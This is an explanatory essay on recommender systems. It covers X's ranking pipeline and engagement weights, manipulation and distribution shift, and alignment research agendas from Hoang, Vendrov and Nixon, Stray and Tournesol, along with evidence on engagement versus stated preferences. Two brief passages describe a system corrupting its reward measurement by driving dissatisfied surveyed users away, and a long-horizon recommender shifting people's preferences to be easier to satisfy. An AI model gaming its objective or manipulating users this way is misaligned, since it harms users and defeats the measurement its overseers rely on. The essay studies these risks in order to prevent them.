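# Designing recommender systems that stay beneficial under diverse values, changing conditions and manipulation

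## How a recommender system works and what can go wrong

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as posts on a social network, videos, songs, news articles or products in a shop. Unlike a search engine, which orders items in response to a query, a recommender can offer something the user did not know to ask for, such as news of an event an hour old. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces the technology to the 1990s and includes among its stakeholders users, content makers, platforms, and non-users who are affected by it.

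Billions of people now use social media. The software behind their feeds chooses items largely by predicting which will produce engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). Critics worry that this favours sensational and polarizing content. A system's ranking objective is the quantity it tries to maximise when it orders items.

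Most platforms keep the details of their recommender systems confidential. X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented exception. It published much of its ranking code in 2023 and has released newer versions since, several of them in 2026. Its feed is the running example here.

### Gathering candidates

No platform can carefully evaluate every post for every user each time someone opens the app, so the system first runs a quick search for candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that in X's 2025 code this search gathers about 1,700 posts per feed. The average user sees only 20 to 30 feed posts a day, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, so nearly all candidates go unseen. Some candidates come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from other accounts, and to find these the system has to guess what the user would care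 about.

The classic method is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from other people's behaviour, without needing a description of the items. If two users have agreed about fifty films, one user's opinion of a new film is evidence of whether the other will like it.

Matrix factorization turns this idea into arithmetic. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, in which the cell rᵤᵢ holds the rating that user u gave item i. Almost all cells are empty, because nobody rates more than a sliver of what exists. The method assigns each user a short list of numbers, a vector pᵤ, and each item a vector qᵢ of the same length, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product):

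predicted rating = pᵤ · qᵢ

Take a user with the vector (2, 0.5). For a film with the vector (1.5, 1) the prediction is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and for a film with the vector (0.5, 2) it is 1 + 1 = 2, so the system recommends the former. Nobody chooses what the two dimensions stand for. Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them, step by step, to make this sum small:

Σ (rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ (Σ ‖pᵤ‖² + Σ ‖qᵢ‖²)

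The left-hand part measures how far the predictions are from the known ratings only. The right-hand part penalises large numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, a user with three ratings could get an extreme vector that fits those three exactly and fails on everything else. After training, the products fill in the empty cells. Practical versions usually add a constant for each user and each item, since some people rate everything highly and some items please almost everyone. Community Notes, X's programme for attaching user-written context to posts, uses a version with these constants.

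Newer systems still use the dot product but compute the vectors differently. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code in May describes one neural network that turns a user's features and past engagement into a vector and another that does the same for posts. The system then retrieves the posts whose vectors have the largest dot products with the user's vector. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

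### Predicting reactions

Once the system has narrowed down the candidates, it can spend more computation on each one. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which it adapted from the Grok-1 model of its sister company xAI. The network takes in the user's recent engagement and estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each candidate post, including liking, replying and reposting, as well as muting the author and reporting the post. X dropped almost all of its hand-written rules about relevance and relies instead on patterns in past behaviour.

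Other companies are moving the same way. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. They also found that such models make a system harder to inspect. They listed 13 places in X's 2025 code where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The parts that decide filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect.

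### Combining the predictions into a score

Fifteen probabilities do not yet give an order. X, like many platforms, multiplies each probability pₖ by a weight wₖ and adds up the results:

score = Σ wₖ pₖ

The weights given to likes and replies can determine which of two posts ranks higher. For example, a user might have a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 4% chance of liking post B and a 6% chance of replying to it.

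| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if like = 1, reply = 10 | Score if like = 1, reply = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 4% | 6% | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Post B ranks well above post A with the heavier reply weight, but A ranks slightly above B when replies and likes have equal weight. The order flips when a reply counts for 1.2 likes. The predictions are the same throughout, and no further data about the two posts would settle which weighting is right. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish between estimating how users will react, which is forecasting, and setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. Engineers who choose the weights are making a value judgment, whether or not they think of it that way.

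The 1:10 ratio in the example matches X's actual weights for a like and a reply. X published its weights in August 2026, and *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link to share it. The negative weights are far larger in magnitude, at −234 for a report and about −59 for muting the author, according to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*.

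The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language account of the release. Some readers misread them and concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023. Reports are so rare that with a small weight they would never affect the order of posts.

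### Re-ranking, logging and retraining

Sorting by score alone can fill a feed with one author or one subject, so X adjusts the order afterwards. According to Antipov, X multiplies the score of each further post from the same author by a smaller number, down to a minimum of 0.25, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and uses a separate component to reorder posts so that adjacent ones are less similar. Giving up some predicted engagement for variety is another value judgment that the platform makes outside the formula.

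As the user scrolls, the system records what it showed and what the user did. These records form part of the input the next time that user opens the feed, and they become training examples for later versions of the model. Retraining keeps the predictions up to date, but the records contain reactions only to items that the system chose to show. If the model wrongly predicts that a user has no interest in chess, the system shows that user no chess and so collects no evidence of the mistake.

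New items pose a related problem because nobody has reacted to them yet. X lifts some new posts by small accounts to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, which gives them an audience and, as a by-product, gives the model data. Antipov reports limits of 1,000 views, 1,000 followers and 24 hours for this boost, though some settings vary between experimental groups.

### Four demands on a beneficial system

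A recommender system can run this loop without errors and still serve people badly. To be robustly beneficial, it has to do good despite moral disagreement, changing conditions, manipulation and unforeseen side effects.

Value diversity means lasting differences between people about what a system should recommend, to themselves or to others. Stray, Halevy and colleagues use a standard example, the conflict between free expression and safety. If a network lets its users say anything, other users may feel threatened. More accurate prediction does not resolve this conflict, because two people can agree completely about what a post contains and how readers will react to it, yet disagree about whether strangers should see it. Using one set of weights for everybody therefore favors some people's values over others'.

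Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the conditions it now faces. Suppose a model is trained on posts from a quiet summer and then used during an election campaign. Its forecasts of replies may become inaccurate, or they may stay accurate while the replies themselves change from conversation to insults, so that a high reply weight rewards something its designers did not intend. The platform also makes changes of its own. Li and Gao note that X cut its reply weight from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5 in August 2026, and it has kept adjusting since. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each code release, gives the weight for "not interested" as −43.2 in August and −55.72 in the latest version.

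Manipulation is deliberate action by users or outsiders to distort what the system recommends. For example, a group might share a link to an opponent's post in a private chat and agree to open and report it. X tries to limit this by counting a negative reaction towards ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed.

A side effect is a consequence of recommendations that the ranking objective does not measure. Li and Gao describe a possible example on X, where ranking may favor posts that link to unreliable news sites. Using about 40 million posts from the 2024 US election, they compared these posts with posts that linked to mainstream sites and had the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes on the unreliable posts and 46.4% on the mainstream ones. A ranker that scores posts by a weighted sum of predicted engagement lets many likes and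 reposts make up for a lack of replies. When Li and Gao rebuilt the ranker in a simulation and reduced the score of any post with few predicted replies and quotes, unreliable posts lost up to about 8% of their share of exposure. However, 74.3% of the 2,083 alternative weightings they tried made the gap between the two groups worse.

The effect is modest and comes from a simulation. In the real data, unreliable posts didn't dominate the feed, and each received about a third as many views as a mainstream post. Still, the advantage can exist without anyone at X intending it, and nothing in the score would reveal it. Another possible side effect is a change in what users want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system trained to maximise its results over a long period has an incentive to shift people's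 preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Why the demands interact

These problems are hard to divide among separate teams because a remedy for one often makes another worse. Frequent retraining helps a model keep up with real changes in behaviour, but it also lets an attacker's false data into the model just as quickly. Openness can also make manipulation easier. When Twitter released its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* warned that people could use the published weights to game the ranking. X's August 2026 release accordingly leaves out the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

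Replies show how these problems overlap. Once authors know that replies raise a post's score, some write posts to attract replies, and a reply becomes weaker evidence that anyone valued the post. This is manipulation, or close to it, and it is also a distribution shift for the model. According to Mick, X now has labels for such posts that exclude predicted replies from their scores, though the public code does not show whether this exclusion is turned on. Someone still has to distinguish bait from an honest question to one's followers, and people will disagree about that too.

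The hardest conflict is between serving minorities and keeping out attackers. For example, 300 accounts, most of them less than a month old, might all approve the same forty posts in one evening when hardly anyone else likes those posts. The accounts may belong to refugees who have just joined the network and are following news from home in their own language, or they may all be fakes run by a single operator. Either way, the table of users and items contains 300 nearly identical rows, and matrix factorization gives the accounts nearly identical vectors.

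A rule that discounts accounts acting in unison stops the operator but also silences the refugees. Without the rule, the refugees get a feed that suits them, but the operator also gets an audience. Adjusting the rule's threshold does not solve this, because an operator who learns the threshold can copy the behaviour of an honest group just below it. Telling the two apart requires information that is not in the table, such as evidence that a different person is behind each account.

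## The research agendas proposed since 2018

Any plan for a better recommender has to assign somebody, or some part of the software, to answer questions of fact, such as whether the 300 accounts belong to refugees or to a single operator, and questions of value, such as how much the refugees' approval should affect what other people see. Researchers have divided this work in quite different ways.

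### Hoang's five-part roadmap

*A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020) offers the most complete division of the alignment problem, which is how to make a system's goals match what people want. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician then at the Swiss university EPFL, wrote the first version in 2018 and uses YouTube as his recurring example. The roadmap has five parts, each feeding the next: data collection, a world model, desirability learning, incentive design and decision-making. Hoang calls them Erin, Dave, Charlie, Bob and Alice.

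Data collection gathers evidence about the video and its effects. The platform already has views, likes and reports, but Hoang also wants outside evidence, such as economic statistics, with cryptographic signatures that help to tell reliable records from forgeries. Collecting more data about people reduces their privacy. Differential privacy eases this conflict by adding random noise so that nobody can learn much about one individual, but Hoang still considers balancing usefulness and privacy a major challenge.

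The world model works out what is probably going on, given that some of the data may be false. Hoang's tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a theory T after seeing data D:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

Suppose organised campaigns push 5% of new videos about vaccines, and that 40% of the pushed videos get a burst of likes in their first hour, compared with 1% of the others. If a video gets such a burst, the probability that a campaign is pushing it rises from 5% to 0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 68%. The model should report both explanations, a campaign and sincere likes, with their probabilities, because there is still almost a one in three chance that the likes are sincere. Nobody yet knows what language such a description of the world should use. Hoang notes that a full description might take billions of pages.

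Desirability learning scores each possible state of the world, for example one in which a million people watch the video and some of them skip a vaccination. Hoang suggests asking people to compare options, fitting a model of each person's preferences to the answers, and giving each option the median of everybody's scores. He acknowledges that one person's score of 5 may not mean the same as another's. People's clicks also differ from their reflective preferences, which are what they would want to want after thought. For example, someone may choose a cat video and still wish they preferred mathematics. Hoang suggests that answers to direct questions may come closer to reflective preferences than behaviour does, but he calls research on the difference neglected. Even a system that identified reflective preferences correctly might lose its users' trust, because people can be repelled by the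 judgments they would make if they were better informed.

Incentive design turns the scores into a reward, the number that the decision-making part learns to maximise. Hoang thinks the expected desirability score itself would be a bad reward, because the system could then gain by corrupting the measurement. If the scores depend on surveys of viewers, for instance, it could bore dissatisfied viewers until they leave the site and answer no more surveys. He would therefore raise the reward when the data are reliable and lower it when the world model is uncertain. Collecting better data uses resources that could do good elsewhere, so the reward also has to limit how much the system devotes to it. Setting such a reward requires an estimate of how well each part is working, which Hoang leaves as an open problem.

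Decision-making chooses the videos. Hoang expects it to use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward and adjusts itself to maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further on counts for about 35% as much. Rare errors worry Hoang most here. A system that is right 99.9999% of the time still errs once in a million decisions, which means thousands of errors a day if it makes billions of them, and attackers will look for exactly those cases. He wants the program to simulate likely outcomes before it acts and to ask for help when it is unsure. He also warns that companies may refuse any safety measure that costs too much performance.

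Hoang hopes that researchers can solve the five problems separately and then combine the solutions, but this seems doubtful for at least one pair, world modeling and desirability learning. A median of everybody's scores depends on who counts as a real person, which the world model has to estimate. If it wrongly classifies the refugees as fake, the median excludes their scores, and no improvement to desirability learning can correct that.

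### Whether the work deserves priority

In May 2019 Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, asked whether people should choose this work over other good causes. They wrote for effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. They call a recommender aligned if it gives users what they would want if they had more information and time to deliberate. For example, it might send each user a monthly summary of the time they spent on politics, sport and education, and let them set the proportions they prefer.

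Vendrov and Nixon based their estimate of the direct benefit on the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which they put at 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year. They assumed that aligned recommenders would make this time 1% better, a gain equal to a million years of healthy life annually. They expected a larger benefit from spillover into work on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. Recommenders already face determined attackers and have to learn from patchy human feedback, so methods that work on them might also help to align AGI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours ranks problems on a logarithmic scale, with climate change at 20 and risks from AI at 27. On that scale, Vendrov and Nixon gave the direct benefit 20 to 23 points and the spillover 23 to 26. Vendrov added that he had very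 low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

They also explained that companies had not already done the work because the research is difficult and risky, and whoever pays for it cannot keep the benefit to themselves. They guessed that ten to thirty people working for three to five years could bring wide adoption three years closer. They warned that a company able to reduce anger could also increase it, and that a half-aligned system might suppress anger that people have good reason to feel.

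In the comments, Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, criticized the post's evidence of harm. Of the four sources it linked to, two were news articles, one described what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one concerned phones and cognitive capacity but did not show that recommenders were responsible. Shah was not convinced either way about whether recommenders caused a major problem. He argued that without a specific problem to fix, nobody can be confident whether a given change will help or hurt.

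Vendrov conceded the first point, and a note added to the post in October 2021 calls the evidence of concrete harm "quite weak and speculative" but says that the main argument does not strongly depend on it. He did not concede the second, because he expected some changes to do good whether or not recommenders were causing harm. His examples were optimising for users' considered judgments in retrospect, letting people talk to the system in plain language, and opening its internals to researchers. Shah replied that each could go wrong. A system trained on considered judgments might steer people away from the mindless fun they wanted, and people might use a plain-language interface to collect evidence that their opponents are terrible. An engineer on Netflix's recommender raised a more basic difficulty. They did not know how to measure whether a recommender is aligned, so they could not tell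 what progress would look like.

Shah's point about direction applies to the 1% in the estimate. Across 100 million person-years, making the time 1% worse does as much harm as making it 1% better does good, and the estimate contains no evidence about which to expect. The objection is weaker against research meant to find out which will happen, such as controlled experiments on feeds, and weakest against Vendrov's wish to let researchers inside.

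Hoang argued in 2020 that aligning today's large-scale algorithms should be the greatest priority, even for people who worry mainly about future AI. Nearly every cause depends on what people know, he reasoned, and people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day, 70% of it through recommendations. Measles killed 140,000 people in 2018, so preventing a tenth of those deaths through better information would have saved 14,000 lives. One reader replied that Hoang had shown the work to be plausibly worthwhile but had not compared it with anything else, and that health problems in poor countries already have well-known solutions. Hoang answered that the effect of recommenders is very hard to quantify. He cited a Facebook experiment in which hiding some emotional posts changed what users wrote, and he took other people's low confidence in their estimates as a sign that the subject was neglected.

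The reader's objection stands because Hoang claimed top priority for recommender systems without assessing the alternatives. The size of YouTube's audience shows how much a change could matter, but not what it would cost or whether outsiders could bring it about. The Facebook experiment is evidence that ranking influences people, but not that changing it would reduce measles deaths. Vendrov and Nixon did use a common scale, but their scores range from level with climate change to just below AI risk, which is too wide a range to settle the order.

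### From single fixes to a shared list of values

Platforms had been adjusting their recommenders for years while this argument went on. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) collected cases of these adjustments and found the same three steps in most of them. A 2020 version listed only Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, because Vendrov and Nixon's employer had withheld their names. The 2021 version lists all five.

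The first step is to notice and name a problem, as happened with clickbait. Staff then need a way to detect it automatically. Early measures included time spent on a page and the ratio of clicks to shares, but most large systems now use a classifier, a model that learns from human-labelled examples to sort items into categories. Finally, engineers change the ranking so that users see less of the unwanted category. The method also works for things a company wants more of. Spotify, for example, called a playlist fair if it contained artists at different levels of popularity. Facebook changed several systems in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", but had published nothing about the effect on users' well-being.

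The cycle takes months or years for each value, and it starts only when designers notice a problem, so problems outside their own circles can wait a long time. Fixing one problem can also cause another. For example, ranking by time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues therefore propose measuring human outcomes better, involving affected people in the design, building systems that learn values through interaction, and giving more weight to informed judgments made in retrospect. Their best example of participation is a food-donation service whose donors, drivers, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own preferences. The service then used the models to vote on deliveries by Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each ranking. The service's designers reported a better distribution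 of food, and participants found the result fairer. A global video platform would find it much harder even to list the people it affects.

In the 2022 synthesis, Stray, Halevy and colleagues tried to identify the full range of values at stake. The 21 authors, from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, merged four existing lists, added their own items, and had about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, rate the result. They argue for discussing values as well as harms, because a rule against false news does not determine which true news a system should show. They do not rank the values, and they consider a general theory premature.

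The first of their eight open problems is the lack of any widely agreed process for choosing values and settling conflicts. Another is that nearly all feedback is behavioural, so they suggest surveying a small share of users and training a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Finding out what a recommender causes will often require experiments on the platform itself, which outside researchers can run only with the company's cooperation. Better controls would have a limited effect, because most controls are used by no more than a few percent of users.

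### Ecosystems and volunteers

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) focuses on how much one group should give up for another, which a list of values does not determine. It proposes planning for the whole ecosystem of users, creators, sellers and advertisers, because giving every user their favourite item today may leave a small creator with too little audience to continue. All three researchers worked at Google Research, and Boutilier had also co-written the 2022 synthesis.

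Boutilier and colleagues borrow from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who have their own interests and private information. It requires the designer to write down a social choice function, which specifies which outcomes are better overall. Suppose one ranking policy gives three groups benefits of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each group 6. The first policy scores higher if the function adds up benefits (21 to 18), but the second scores higher if the function counts only the worst-off group (6 to 1). Boutilier and colleagues call the choice of function the elephant in the room. They ask who should shape it and who should make the final decision, but don't answer either question.

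*Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon et al., 2021) presents a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos two at a time and decide which of each pair deserves wide recommendation. A browser extension displays the resulting scores on YouTube, so the project doesn't need the company's permission. Its premise is that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on data that anyone can tamper with, so secure human judgments have to come first. The project therefore builds the roadmap's data collection and desirability learning before the rest.

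The paper lists fourteen research challenges, and several of them conflict. Young men who like technology will probably be overrepresented among the volunteers, so the project considers giving more voting power to people from underrepresented groups. It also considers giving more to experts on subjects such as vaccines, who may well come from the overrepresented groups. To keep out fake accounts, the project verified people through email addresses from trusted institutions, which shut out most potential contributors. Other challenges take up Hoang's earlier questions. The project records response times and slider movements to try to learn which answers reflect careful thought. Hoang and colleagues think the hardest challenge may be using the scores as a large recommender's objective without the scores losing their meaning once the system optimises for them.

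### Who decides, for whom, and with what access

| Agenda | Who decides what is good | Main unit | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoang, roadmap | Everybody, through a median of estimated reflective preferences | Society | Control of data, reward and ranking |
| Vendrov and Nixon | Each user, after reflection | User | Jobs inside companies, or outside pressure on them |
| Stray, Vendrov and colleagues | Affected groups, in place of designers alone | Users and others affected | Changes to training and ranking |
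| Stray, Halevy and colleagues | Public debate, by a process still to be found | Individuals and society | Internal data and experiments |
| Boutilier and colleagues | Whoever sets the social choice function | Ecosystem | Control of ranking, long-run data on users and creators |
| Hoang and colleagues, Tournesol | Verified volunteers | Society | None to collect and show scores; cooperation to change YouTube's own ranking |

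Whether an agenda aims to serve each user or society as a whole can reverse what a system should recommend. Suppose a man still wants anti-vaccination videos after long thought. A system designed to serve each user's considered wishes would show him more of them. If the system were meant to serve society, its designers would also have to consider his neighbours' risk of measles and justify overruling him about his own feed.

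Access to users and legitimacy also tend not to go together. Google's researchers could in principle test a new objective on a very large audience, but no public body has asked them to decide how to distribute the benefits among users. Tournesol's volunteers publish their scores openly and need no company's consent, but their extension reaches only people who install it. The 2022 synthesis comes closest to combining access and legitimacy, through collaboration between companies and outside researchers, but the company can still refuse.

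### What researchers carried forward in 2025 and 2026

Tournesol has the clearest line of follow-up technical work. Its founders asked people to compare items rather than rate them because people use rating scales so differently. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser, Hoang and colleagues (2026) revisit that choice with a model that learns from both comparisons and ratings. They identify a realistic setting, where the order of the top items matters most, in which the combination beats either kind of answer alone. They also prove that the model is monotone, meaning roughly that a better judgment of an item never lowers its score. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) pursues the same guarantee for models that extend a person's judgments to items they have not compared, which was one of the fourteen challenges. *On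 Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) studies monotonicity in the training of language models. All three papers belong to the desirability part of Hoang's roadmap, and none supplies the reward design that he left open.

The values agenda has spread more widely but less precisely. Stray moved on to testing alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, cites the paper on single fixes. In *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) invited specialists in recommenders, AI safety and human-computer interaction to work on trust, fairness and well-being. Writers still link to Vendrov and Nixon's post, as in a February 2026 essay on ideological fanaticism, but mostly as a reference in their own arguments.

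Most research on recommenders has continued as before. In *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024) say the typical paper proposes a new algorithm and tests its accuracy on old film or shopping data, without involving any users. Gains on such tests often fail to carry over into practice, and Netflix never deployed the winning entry of its million-dollar prize. They want researchers to choose socially important problems and to follow real people over time. A year later, *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) again urged the field to stop treating clicks or accuracy as the goal and to support reflection, fairness and trust.

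## What the ranking objective should measure

Designers who stop treating clicks as the goal need another objective. A platform cannot observe whether a post benefited its reader, so it ranks by things it can observe or predict. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are what people choose, from stated preferences, which are what they say they want. The two often differ, and both can differ from reflective preferences, which are what people would want after careful thought.

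### Engagement and retention

Engagement is by far the most plentiful signal, because people produce it whenever they use an app. It is also tied to individual posts, so a recommender can use predicted clicks or replies to choose which post to show someone next. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that a goal such as keeping users entertained is too general to guide that choice. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) describes engagement as a means to retention, which is what companies mostly want, meaning that people keep coming back.

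Experiments support that link. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected the evidence after a daylong workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The normal feeds in such comparisons also use quality scores and many other terms, so the difference is not due to predicted engagement alone. Workshop participants thought that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, best predict whether someone will return.

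However, a user's action can mean many things. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony may like the singer, the ceremony or the dress. People also pay attention to things they dislike. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, warns that ranking can surface the "car crash we can't look away from", Social Media Today reports.

These errors do not simply average out. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms and found that a user's links to lower-quality news drew more engagement than the same user's links to better sources, even on left-leaning platforms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis in which the posts with the widest reach, especially the top 1–2%, got fewer "good for the world" ratings and more "bad for the world" ratings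 than average.

Retention reflects a later and calmer decision than a click does. At both Facebook and YouTube, a two-week test would have favored the wrong feed. Facebook removed some quality terms, including penalties for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

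Retention is hard to optimise because it provides only one fact per user per day, whether they came back, and that fact doesn't show which posts influenced them. Finding the weights that maximise retention would take many large, long experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to do it. People also return out of habit or because their friends are there, so even a perfect retention model would not measure benefit.

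### Controls and surveys

Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) describes a "not interested" button, which lets people deliberately indicate what they don't want to see. Few people press such buttons. On Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Defaults also matter a great deal. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default.

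These signals are sparse but informative. Facebook trained a model to predict who would click the X in the corner of a post. When it used the model in ranking, survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Improving ranking with these signals is separate from making people feel in control. Stray, Halevy and colleagues note that fake controls can raise satisfaction, and that users may not notice even large effects of real ones.

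People also cannot use buttons to ask for something the feed has never shown them. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes letting people ask for what they want in ordinary language, such as long history videos they have not tended to watch. Some workshop participants liked the idea but wondered why people who do not use the buttons would make written requests.

A small group of heavy users produces most clicks and reports. Surveys avoid this problem because the platform randomly chooses whom to ask and about which post. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used survey answers to predict how other users would answer. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which is low. Survey results depend on the wording of the question. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that the answers hardly separate decent posts from excellent ones.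 A company can also search for an innocuous question whose answers happen to justify a controversial demotion.

When Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports better engagement, retention and satisfaction after a similar change to the ranking of short videos. Viewers rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today quotes Meta's figures, which show that recommendations matched true interests 48.3% of the time before the surveys and more than 70% afterwards. If Meta used the survey both to train the model and to measure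 the match, part of that rise reflects better prediction of survey answers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive".

Platforms can also ask people about their lives or overall experience instead of single posts. The answers come closer to measuring what matters, but they barely change when the ranking does. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" changes and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the changes and a group that had gone six months without them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ranking changes across the industry usually shift broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little to guide everyday decisions. A feed may still affect society in ways that experiments on individuals miss. For the near term, Cunningham and colleagues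 see the most promise in wider use of surveys about individual posts, together with better measures of quality. Several platforms told them that models based on these surveys correlate with long-term retention, but they knew of no clear public evidence for this.

### Considered judgments

Tournesol asks people which of two videos deserves to be widely recommended. This kind of question takes the most effort to answer and probably comes closest to capturing what people prefer on reflection, because they have to weigh the videos against each other and can consider other people's interests. A statistical model then turns the comparisons into scores.

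Careful pairwise comparisons are sparser than any other signal. A hundred videos form 4,950 pairs, and a careful judge has to watch both videos in each pair they compare. Some judges will also choose the video they think they ought to admire. According to Hoang, scores based on these comparisons need only be good enough to avoid disasters such as severe misinformation or major discrimination. A few thousand careful judgments about the most widely seen videos could be more useful for that purpose than billions of clicks, though they would help little in ranking a friend's holiday photos.

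### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured how far engagement and stated preferences diverge. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline and hid them in the meantime. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

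The chronological list controls for whom the user follows. If a timeline were full of angry posts only because its owner follows angry people, both lists would be full of them.

| Outcome | Engagement timeline minus chronological timeline, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
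| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political choices, which also expressed the most anger. Readers reported more of all four emotions the survey covered, including happiness and anger, when they read the algorithm's choices. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, on the theory that good moods bring people back.

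They then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one avoided the extra content from the reader's own side and greatly reduced hostility.

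The re-ranking drew on a very small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, and the pool may have included few respectful tweets from political opponents. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The audit shows that engagement and stated preferences differ on politics, but because participants gave quick yes-or-no answers about tweets, it cannot show that they would endorse those answers on reflection.

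A newer study finds a gap on X using a different measure, users' basic values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about values such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

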